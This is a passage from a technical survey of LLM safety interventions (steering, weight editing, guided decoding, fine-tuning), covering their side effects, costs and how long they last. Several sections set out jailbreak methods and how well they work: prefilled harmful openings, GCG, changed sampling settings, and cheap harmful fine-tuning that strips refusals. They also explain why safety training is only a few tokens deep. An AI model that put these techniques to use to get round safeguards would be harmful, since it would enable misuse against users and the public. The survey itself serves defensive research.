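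The repaired vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. On XSTest, they raised false refusals by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. In one test on Llama, removing both limits raised false refusals by 50 points.

Both Qwen models ended up safer than they had been without steering, because the safety loss keeps rewarding extra refusal after the damage from steering has been repaired. A developer who moves the steering vector to another model would also have to move or relearn the repair.

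### Limiting steering to the requests that need it

*Conditional steering* checks the request first and adds the vector only if the request seems relevant. In SteeringSafety, it changed refusal as much as unrestricted steering did, with side effects close to those of the carefully filtered settings. It did poorly with bias, probably because questions that test for bias look like ordinary questions and trigger the vector too often.

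An alternative is to train the model to tolerate steering. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat so that its replies to harmless requests stayed the same with or without a vector. The training minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\text{KL}(p_v(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $p_v$ is the steered model's distribution, $p$ is the original model's distribution and $x$ is a harmless request. Harmful requests look different from the training data, so steering still affected them.

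Under moderate steering, the model trained to tolerate steering scored 6.43 on MT-Bench. The original model scored 6.05 under the same steering and 6.53 without any. At the strongest setting, the tolerant model scored 5.17 and the original 4.67, so the training prevented only part of the decline. Steering also improved safety less than ordinary training did. Moderate steering of the tolerant model reduced successful jailbreaks from 20.3% to 17.7%, while a LoRA adapter trained with DPO reduced them to 14.3% with the same MT-Bench score of 6.43.

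The team also tried conditional steering, which is only as selective as the classifier that decides when to steer. With Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, the original model did about as well as the specially trained one. A classifier that needed less compute and used the model's own activations wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, made the decision separately for every token. Let $\rho$ be a token's position along the desired direction and $m$ the boundary between good and bad behaviour. One of their methods leaves a token alone if $\rho \ge m$ and otherwise moves it by

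$$2\alpha(m-\rho).$$

If the boundary is 2 and $\alpha$ is 1, a token at 0.5 moves to 3.5, one at 1.9 moves only to 2.1, and one at 2.5 doesn't move. The researchers used malicious system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back. Selective and uniform steering both restored much of the good behaviour, but selective steering preserved general ability better. Uniform steering also made the models repeat themselves much more in long conversations.

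### Damage from weight edits

Most recent tests of weight editing change facts, not safety behaviour. They are still relevant because the mechanism is similar. After $n$ edits, the weight matrix is

$$W_n = W + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta W_i,$$

so an unrelated activation $h$ picks up an extra $\sum_i \Delta W_i h$. If each edit adds a disturbance of size 0.01 in a random direction, 10,000 edits add up to about 1. If they all push the same way, the total is 100.

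In the tests for *ManiEdit* (2026), two existing editing methods reduced Qwen2.5 7B's scores on three language tasks to almost zero after 100 edits. A third, MOSE, did the same after 500. Guessing would score far above zero on tasks with two possible answers, so these edited models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The model edited with ManiEdit scored within one or two percentage points of the unedited model.

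Developers tend to report good results for their own editors. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced MOSE, found that the method preserved general ability in Llama 3 8B. Those edits changed short facts, whereas ManiEdit's tests used longer passages and a different model. *HiEdit* (2026) reports sharp declines for rival methods after 5,000 edits and strong performance for its own after 20,000. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that making thousands of edits at once with MEMIT or AlphaEdit badly damaged mathematics and language understanding, while its own method did little harm.

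Broader evaluations are less encouraging. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of every method it tested on Llama 3.1 8B eventually declined as edits accumulated. Single edits could also do harm. With ROME, an early method, the model's score on knowledge that should have stayed the same fell from 56.7 to 23.4. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) found that successive edits with most methods nearly destroyed performance on unrelated programming tasks. GRACE was an exception, and it stores its corrections separately and leaves the original weights unchanged.

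The figures for thousands of edits apply to a plan to patch each new weakness with another edit, but not directly to a single safety edit, which is usually one calculated change. Even a single edit can greatly reduce a model's utility, as Steer2Edit did in Llama 2 70B.

### Why guidance introduces errors

Guided decoding transfers the guide's other preferences to the target model along with those about safety. In proxy tuning, any mistake the small model learned in fine-tuning also affects the target's logits. Suppose the target gives the correct next token a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%. If the guide raises the wrong token's logit by one relative to the correct token's, the correct token's probability falls to 97.3%. Over 100 such tokens, the chance of making no mistake drops from 37% to 7%, assuming errors are independent. Guided decoding can also pass on excessive caution, as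 when ALIGNBEAM made Llama refuse far more XSTest prompts.

Another problem with methods that score unfinished text is that the opening of a reply may not show whether it will end safely. Suppose a reply begins "To kill the", and 70% of the target's possible endings are safe. A perfect classifier would give this opening a value of 0.7. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would block it, including the safe endings, while a threshold of 0.6 would let it through, including the harmful ones. A better classifier can't solve this, since the deciding word hasn't appeared yet. This is one reason the value filter described earlier changed so many replies that would have been safe anyway.

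Waiting for more text gives the classifier more evidence, but by then the user may have seen part of a harmful answer. Generating several complete replies before choosing one avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if every candidate is bad or the judge ranks refusals above useful answers.

### Effects on minority groups

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that reduce toxic text by further training or during decoding. In both automatic tests and human ratings, the detoxified models became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority identities. The researchers traced this to misleading patterns in the toxicity datasets.

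Such a pattern can arise if a group's name appears more often in abusive comments than in other comments. Suppose a non-toxic guide gives the name a probability of 2% as the next word, and a toxic guide gives it 10%. DExperts doubles the difference between the two guides' logits, so the name's odds would fall by a factor of 25 compared with a word that has the same probability under both guides, even in a friendly sentence. An automatic toxicity score may not reveal the loss, because if the classifier has learned the same pattern, it will score text that avoids the name as less toxic.

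Later steering studies found related problems. In SteeringSafety, conditional steering that reduced stereotyped answers in Qwen2.5 7B could make the model worse at rejecting openly toxic statements about groups. Li and colleagues found that a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly towards refusal and made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests, possibly because refusal training includes many hateful requests about minorities and the model links the topic itself with refusing. Neither study compared reply quality across dialects, so they don't show whether the 2021 problem persists in current chat models.

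### Detecting, limiting and reversing the effects

| Intervention | How to detect side effects | How to limit them | How to reverse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples | Test the finished model | Add harmless examples | Restore the old weights or remove the adapter |
| Weight edit | Test after each edit | Edit fewer components | Restore the old weights |
| Steering vector | Compare replies with and without it, at each strength | Steer only flagged requests or tokens | Set the strength to zero |
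| Guided decoding | Record which tokens the guide changed | Guide only openings or risky tokens | Switch off the guide |

Guided decoding is the easiest to inspect, because the software has the target model's prediction at every step and can record where the guide disagrees with it. This record doesn't show whether the guide made the reply better. With steering, developers can compare two complete replies to the same request, but they have to repeat the comparison whenever they change the strength. A trained or edited model needs only one round of testing per version, although the tests may miss some side effects.

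An adapter gives data-level interventions some of the flexibility of steering, because developers can keep it separate from the original weights, load it only for suspicious requests and remove it if it causes problems. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in three rounds, each with new kinds of attack. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score stayed at 53.7%, compared with 44.7% after three rounds of DPO on all weights. The two versions used different loss functions, so LoRA may not explain the whole difference.

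## What does each kind cost to build and to run?

Fine-tuning costs money before a model goes into service, while guided decoding adds to the cost of every reply. Steering vectors and weight edits cost little to run, but developers usually have to tune them for each model. A small safety fine-tune can cost under $100 in computing, and testing the model afterwards can take as long as training it.

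### Adding up the cost

The total cost has four parts: building the data or the guide, adapting each model, testing each model, and the extra computation for every reply. As a formula, it is

$$\text{total} = B + M(A + E) + Qc.$$

$B$ is the one-time cost of building the dataset, vector or guide, and $M$ is the number of models. $A$ is the cost of adapting each model, and $E$ is the cost of evaluating it. $Q$ is the total number of replies from all models, and $c$ is the extra cost of each reply.

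For a data-level intervention, $A$ is a training run and $c$ is close to zero, unless the training makes replies longer. For a steering vector, $A$ is mostly the search for a layer and strength. For a guide model, $A$ can be small but $c$ is not. Some methods move work from $A$ to $B$, as *SafeGene* does by building one reusable adapter per model family.

Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning one model costs $500 and guided decoding adds $0.001 to each reply. If everything else costs the same, they break even at 500 ÷ 0.001 = 500,000 replies per model. A service that writes 2,700 replies a day would get there in about six months. Guided decoding would be cheaper for a service that writes fewer than 500,000 replies before replacing its model.

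The result changes if somebody has to build the guide first. Suppose the guide costs $2,000 and a suitable safety dataset already exists.

| Models | Replies per model | Fine-tuning | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $500 | $2,100 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $500 | $3,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |

With four models or fewer, the guide can't save money, because fine-tuning them all costs at most $2,000. With 20 models, the guide is cheaper than fine-tuning for up to 400,000 replies per model. A shared guide therefore suits an organisation with many lightly used models, such as a specialist model for each department.

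### What data and training cost

Synthetic training data can be cheap. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to write conversations about using software tools. Each conversation cost about 1.5 cents, including rejected attempts, or $75 for 5,000. Safety data may cost more per usable example because strict filters reject so much of it. The STAR-1 team kept 1,000 examples from 41,000 requests. At 1.5 cents per request, those requests would cost $615, or about 62 cents for each example kept.

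Training costs depend on GPU-hours, each an hour's use of one of the processors that run these models. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on open models with DPO. Each run took roughly 20 GPU-hours, including evaluation. Access to OpenAI models cost about $400 more for the study as a whole.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gives a recent Amazon price of $21.96 an hour for a machine with eight A100 GPUs, or $2.74 per GPU. At that price, 20 GPU-hours cost about $55. The study's adapters, trained for a security task rather than for refusals, took an average of 3.4 hours each to train on Llama 3.1 8B. Training all 108 adapters cost about $1,012 with eight training at once, but would have cost $8,093 one at a time, with the other seven GPUs idle.

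Reinforcement learning costs more. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports 232 to 240 A100 GPU-hours for a full training cycle, or about $650 at the same Amazon price. The $500 in the illustrative case is therefore realistic for GPU time, but towards the high end for models of this size.

LoRA usually reduces the memory needed for training, but not always the GPU-hours. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), LoRA reduced GPU-hours for two of three models but increased them for the third, because its best LoRA run had a longer schedule. LoRA can also reduce the data needed for safety training, since the adapter that Mou and colleagues trained for Llama needed no general examples.

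### Measured running costs

Si and colleagues timed several methods on the same GPU, using questions from MT-Bench. The table gives their averages for Llama 2 7B. Time per token is the time for a reply divided by its length in tokens, so it includes the time spent processing the prompt.

| Method | Seconds per reply | Tokens per reply | Milliseconds per token | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
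| No intervention | 8.62 | 324 | 26.6 | 26.4 GB |
| Llama 2 safety prompt | 8.45 | 300 | 28.1 | 26.5 GB |
| CAA, refusal vector | 10.77 | 403 | 26.8 | 26.5 GB |
| SEA for truthfulness | 10.20 | 341 | 29.9 | 29.1 GB |
| DoLa, upper layers | 10.42 | 237 | 43.9 | 26.4 GB |
| ROSE | 19.31 | 356 | 54.3 | 27.4 GB |

The steering vector (CAA) hardly changes the time per token, so most of the difference in running time comes from how it changes the length of the replies. With the vector, the model took 25% longer to respond, and its replies were 24% longer. Users have to wait for the extra text, and operators have to pay for it. On Mistral 7B, the same method made replies 5% shorter, and the average time fell from 8.93 to 8.39 seconds.

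ROSE doubles the time per token because it runs the model a second time at every step. It also did so on Llama 3.1 70B, where the average reply took 68.6 seconds instead of 32.6. DoLa took 65% longer per token on Llama 2 7B, but its replies were 27% shorter, so the time per reply rose by only 21%.

Si and colleagues describe ROSE as the most demanding method for both time and memory. ROSE does add the most memory while generating a reply, but SEA reaches a higher peak because it loads large matrices beforehand. On the 70B model, those matrices took 7.4 GB. They also made the model unusable, as described earlier, and it kept writing for about 500 tokens, apparently the maximum. Replies took 58.8 seconds on average, so a failed intervention can also take longer to run.

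These times also give a rough idea of $c$. ROSE adds 10.7 seconds to a reply from Llama 2 7B, which costs about $0.008 at the Amazon price if the GPU handles one request at a time. A $500 fine-tune would then break even after only about 61,000 replies. Commercial services process many requests together, which lowers the cost of each, so $c$ may be closer to $0.001 for a busy service.

A prompt also needs little extra memory or computation to run. Zhengxuan Wu, in *On representation steering* (2025), estimates the overhead for a typical 7B model in a conversation of 4,096 tokens. A 100-token safety prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory that holds the conversation, while a steering vector adds about 0.02%. The extra computation is well under 1% for either. Wu concludes that efficiency is a weak reason to prefer steering to prompting, because steering also needs extra files and changes to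 the software. Developers can avoid most of that work if they can store the vector in the model's bias terms.

### The cost of ALIGNBEAM

ALIGNBEAM, which guides the opening of a reply across different tokenizers, is much slower. In Chawla and colleagues' tests with three candidate replies, Llama 3.1 8B took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3, about five times as long. The other models took about 4.6 to 6.5 times as long. The paper lists DeepSeek-Math at 6.61 times, but its own figures of 5.6 and 25.8 seconds give 4.6.

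Finishing the three replies takes about 69% of the time, and mixing the two models' predictions takes most of the rest. Using a single reply and three guided tokens reduces the total to about twice the normal time and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

The judge model that picks the safest reply adds less than the compute it uses might suggest. When the developers removed it for Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench and from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest, so the judge mainly helps to limit over-refusal.

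In the same tests, proxy tuning took about five times as long as normal, but it had to produce three replies, which it doesn't normally do. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as normal, even though a fixed sentence needs no second model. Part of the measured extra time may therefore come from the test software or from differences in reply length. Replies in the safety tests stopped at 150 tokens, so the guided opening probably accounts for a smaller share of the time in longer replies.

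### Memory, storage and serving software

A model stored with 16 bits per weight needs 2 GB of memory for every billion parameters. ALIGNBEAM's 3B guide therefore adds 6 GB to the 16 GB needed for an 8B target. Proxy tuning needs two small models, and a pair of 7B models adds 28 GB. That more than doubles the memory needed for a 13B target but adds a fifth for a 70B one. Each guide also needs its own working memory for every conversation in progress.

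Storage matters when customers need different safety policies. Ten fully fine-tuned copies of an 8B model take up 160 GB. *ALTO* (2026) reports that LoRA typically adds less than 1% to a model's parameters, so one shared model with ten adapters would need less than 18 GB. A steering vector for one layer takes up about 8 KB. Developers can also store weight edits as small differences from the original model, but they need a full copy of each edited model to run it without special software.

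The serving software may also need changes. A fine-tuned or permanently edited model runs like any other, but steering needs code inside the model's layers, and that code has to apply the right vector to each request if customers have different policies. Guided decoding software has to keep two models synchronized at every token and combine their predictions before choosing the next token. *ALTO* notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell LoRA training as a service, which spares customers most of the engineering work for that kind of intervention.

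### Making guided decoding faster

Many services already run a second model to save time. In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts the first three of four proposed tokens and replaces the fourth with its own choice, it has produced four tokens in one pass instead of four.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses the same small model as both draft model and safety guide. The software tracks how often the small model and the target model agree. Low agreement suggests a harmful request, because the guide would refuse it while the target would comply, so the software then gives the guide more weight. A 1.1B guide cut the time per token to 92% of normal for Vicuna 7B, 89% for Llama 2 7B and 71% for Llama 2 13B. SafeDecoding, an older method that guides only the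 first few tokens, took 102% to 107% of the normal time.

With the guide, attacks that supply a harmful opening of 20 tokens succeeded 5% of the time on the 13B model, down from 32%. Accuracy in school mathematics also fell, from 32% to 27%. The guide must share the target model's vocabulary, and Vicuna needed different guidance strengths from the Llama models.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier instead of a safety guide. The classifier reads the large model's activations while that model checks the draft. If a passage looks unsafe, the software deletes it, inserts a reminder to refuse harmful requests and has the draft model generate 20 alternatives. On Qwen3 32B, this reduced the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak from 65% to 7%, but refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 1% to 10%.

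SafeSpec ran at 2.06 times normal speed on ordinary questions, while the same speculative method without the safety check ran at 2.14 times. Adding the check would therefore slow a service that already uses that method by about 4%. SafeDecoding ran at 0.82 times normal speed in the same test. A service that switched to it from the speculative method would also lose the speed-up, making it 2.6 times slower.

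The cost of a selective method depends on the traffic. Under attack, SafeSpec stepped in almost four times per request and slowed to 0.87 times normal speed. If a share $f$ of requests are attacks and all requests would normally take equally long, the average time relative to normal is

$$\frac{1-f}{2.06} + \frac{f}{0.87}.$$

When attacks make up 1% of the traffic, the service still runs 2.03 times as fast as ordinary decoding. It would be slower than ordinary decoding only if attacks made up more than three-quarters of the traffic.

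SafeSpec's classifier has only 13 million parameters for the 32B model, but developers must train a new one for each target, as with the value filter described earlier. A separate guard model that reads finished text doesn't need retraining for each target. With a 0.6B guard that replaced unsafe replies with a fixed refusal, jailbreaks succeeded 2% of the time, but the system refused 22% of XSTest requests. *CARE* (2025) runs a guard during generation and rewinds when it finds a problem. Its safer settings make users wait longer for text and can gradually lower the quality of the replies.

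### Retuning and testing after a move

The cost of moving an intervention to a new model includes testing every setting that developers try. Manev's search for a steering layer and strength covered 720 combinations. If each combination needed 100 replies at the 8.62 seconds per reply measured for Llama 2 7B, the search would take 172 GPU-hours and cost about $470, almost as much as the fine-tune in the illustrative case. Processing replies in batches or testing fewer layers would reduce the cost.

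Safety tests must cover both harmful and harmless requests. Chawla and colleagues' ten test sets contain about 4,500 requests. At 16.9 seconds per reply, running them once with ALIGNBEAM on Llama 3.1 8B would take 21 hours, not counting the time for a judge model to score the replies. That is about as long as the 20 GPU-hour LoRA run above, and it covers only one setting. Human review can cost even more. At $60 an hour and one minute per reply, reviewing 500 replies would add $500.

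Published training costs often leave out supporting work such as evaluation. *Two to Tango* (2026), which compares ways of choosing data for safe fine-tuning, excludes evaluation and judge models from its cost figures. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a total of 109 GPU-hours and $88.60 for all the work on a set of small safety classifiers. The main experiment's training runs took 45 of those hours, and trial runs, data generation, follow-up experiments and setup took the rest.

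Changes that only make a model faster need safety tests too. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) examined versions of speculative decoding that accept more of the draft model's tokens. These versions were faster and lost little on ordinary benchmarks, but attacks succeeded much more often. Such tests can be large. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used 48,072 samples to check whether speculative decoding affects safety.

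Developers who share a guide across models don't have to retrain each model, but they still have to test each one. If 20 models use the same guide, updating it changes the replies of all 20. At 21 GPU-hours per model, a full round of tests would take about 420 GPU-hours.

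## How long does the protection last?

Safety training can weaken quickly when someone fine-tunes the model again, even on harmless examples. A guide model stays the same when the model it steers changes, but it protects users only while the operator runs it. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has held up best against deliberate retraining, although it removes particular knowledge rather than a general willingness to help with harmful requests.

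A safeguard may have to survive four kinds of change or attack. A customer may fine-tune the model for a new task. Its developer may release a new version or a compressed copy. Users may write prompts designed to get around the safeguard, and someone who holds the weights may remove it. A safeguard that survives one of these may not survive the others.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

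In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without seeing its weights. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca also made both models less safe, but to a lesser extent. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with refusing.

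Newer models have the same problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples for five epochs in batches of 20, which is only 25 updates. When the updates changed every weight, the share of harmful replies to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen.

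The team also gave some copies of the models extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning. The table shows the share of Llama's replies that were harmful.

| Extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

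The extra safety training removed all harmful replies at first but didn't reliably make the protection last. After fine-tuning, the model trained on 256 extra safety examples was less safe than the one with none in all three tests. A perfect safety score at release is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave after a customer fine-tunes it. LoRA protected Llama well in a short run but much less in a long one. Qwen did better, with 9.1% harmful replies after LoRA training on 5,000 examples without extra safety training.

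Guo and colleagues' harsh full fine-tuning also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a careful developer would probably have rejected the resulting model. But Qwen lost less than five points, so refusal can collapse while most general ability remains.

Other fine-tuning runs did less damage. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on three ordinary tasks. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school mathematics. For a Gemma 7B chat model, it stayed below 3% on all three. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct substantially less safe.

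Choosing the examples carefully helps only somewhat. Guo and colleagues picked 100 Alpaca examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety, and the rate of harmful replies was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A poor choice can do a lot of harm. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%.

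### What the model still knows

The fine-tuned models could apparently still detect harmful requests. Guo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into logits and compared those for refusal words with those for compliance words. In the weakened Llama model, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew more. The audio study also found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left harm detection intact.

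Guo and colleagues also copied the final-layer activation from the safe model into the weakened one, which restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance logits. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure. This evidence is weak because a model computes its logits directly from that activation, so copying it almost guarantees the same output.

The repair experiments are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought harmful replies back to 0% after a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what counts as harmful across many subjects, so most of that knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, so a developer using this repair would need to test the model on harmless requests too.

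### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues trace much of this fragility to the way refusals begin. Llama 2 7B Chat started 96% of its replies to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see where safety training had changed the model, the researchers gave the chat model and its base version the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

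The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model opens its reply with "Sure" to 0.1%, but replies that open that way still turn harmful 90% of the time. The risk from that opening is then 0.09%. If an attacker can insert "Sure" at the start of the reply, the risk rises to 90%. If harmless fine-tuning raises the probability of "Sure" to 50%, the risk is 45%, even though the rest of the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

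Even a base model can look safe if its reply starts with a refusal. Starting the Llama 2 7B base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining how such a sentence usually continues, so safety training could achieve most of its goal by making that opening more likely.

Ordinary safety data does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

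Fine-tuning also changes the model fastest at the opening of a response. A safe model gives a low probability to the first tokens of an answer that complies with a harmful request, so those tokens have the highest loss and produce the largest updates. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

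### Protecting the opening, or going deeper

One remedy is to keep later fine-tuning from changing the opening much. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the loss so that the update for each token $y_t$ has a weight of

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safe model before fine-tuning and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. At the start the two are identical and every weight is 1. Suppose training then makes a token 2.7 times as likely, so that the logarithm is −1. The team set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, which cuts the weight to 0.24. For later tokens, $\beta_t$ is 0.1 and the weight is still 0.95, so the model can go on learning the task.

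With this constraint, the rate of harmful replies after training on 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For training on conversation summaries, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the quality of the summaries was almost the same. The constraint reduced performance more in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Whoever runs the training must also agree to use it.

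The other remedy is to teach the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. The team built 256 examples of replies that switch to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of such an answer, and mixed them with ordinary requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
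| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training worked best against the attack it most resembled. GCG, which searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely, still succeeded about half as often as it did before the training. The model also kept more of its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

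If safety depends mostly on the opening of a response, the three kinds of intervention should fail in different ways. Ordinary safety data should be vulnerable to anything that changes the first tokens. A steering vector that acts on every token should keep working after a bad opening, though this is a prediction, not a measured result. Guided decoding should need only a few guided tokens for direct requests, and the ALIGNBEAM tests support this. In runs that gave the guide more weight than usual, Chawla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% of AdvBench prompts with three guided tokens and 97.3% with twenty.

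Later work generally accepts that ordinary safety training is shallow and looks for ways to deepen it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to reply, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to a model's tendency to continue whatever it has already begun, and argues that models should be able to recover at any point in a reply.

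The model may already have the information it needs to recover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations at that marker separate harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than those at the latest word, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer. An operator could use these activations to check a reply well after its opening.

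*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers have traced refusal to a few components only in particular models and under particular attacks. These results don't show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

### Do vectors and edits survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning usually keeps a model's dimensions and layers, so an old steering vector still fits, but it may no longer point towards refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training, the step that turns a base model into a chat model, changed the refusal direction. Adapting a finished chat model to a subject such as medicine may change that direction less.

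At least one study has tested this directly. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added refusal directions to the weights of one layer in a medical version of Llama 2 7B Chat. The GCG attack succeeded 31% of the time on the unchanged medical model, 25% with the medical model's own refusal direction added, and 4% with the original chat model's direction added.

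However, the original direction worked best at a different layer, the one where refusal was clearest in the medical model. GCG still succeeded 20% of the time when the direction was applied at its old layer. A developer who reuses the vector with all its old settings may therefore lose much of the benefit.

The comparison may have favored the original direction. The researchers took it from the last token of the prompt, where their analysis suggests the edit is most selective, but took the medical model's direction from four tokens earlier. The experiment shows that the original direction still works, but not that old directions are generally better than new ones.

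Fine-tuning had also weakened the signal that the vector relies on. The layer's output along each refusal direction was about a quarter smaller in the medical model, mostly because earlier layers passed on less of the signal. This loss affects a weight edit that amplifies the signal more than a steering vector that adds a fixed amount to it. For example, if the signal falls from 4 to 3, the result of multiplying it by 1.5 falls from 6 to 4.5, while the result of adding 2 falls only from 6 to 5.

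### Restoring safety without retraining

Chhabra and colleagues turned this into a repair called SPECTRA. It runs the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and finds the main directions in one layer's output. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto those directions and $r$ is the original model's refusal direction, the repaired weights are

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W.$$

The repair adds $\alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\,r$ to a layer output $h$. This term is large when the output resembles those produced by harmful prompts and close to zero when it doesn't. The repair requires only the original model's refusal direction and a set of harmful prompts, with no training or examples from the specialist subject.

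The table shows the attack success rate for GCG and for harmful requests about each model's own subject.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG before | GCG after | Subject requests before | Subject requests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 31% | 6% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66% | 43% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62% | 47% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 36% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
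| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66% | 1% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

Both Gemma models improved greatly, but the Llama finance model remained easy to attack with GCG. All three Llama models had refused all 100 direct harmful requests before the repair, so their fine-tuning had done much less damage than the harsh recipe in Guo and colleagues' tests. For these models, SPECTRA mostly improved resistance to attacks and to harmful requests about their subject.

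General ability changed little, though the Gemma finance model lost five points on one reading test. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 points on a test made of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Few of these look dangerous, so the test is much easier to pass than XSTest. Older steering methods did far worse on it. One raised refusals by an average of 94 points, probably because the steering was applied too strongly.

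The repair isn't automatic, because the researchers had to choose the layer, the strength $\alpha$ and the number of directions for each model. Further fine-tuning could also weaken the repair, since it is stored in ordinary weights, and the developer might have to repeat it. The ten safety examples that worked for Guo and colleagues may be a simpler repair for a developer who can train the model, but the two studies used different models and attacks.

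### New versions and compressed copies

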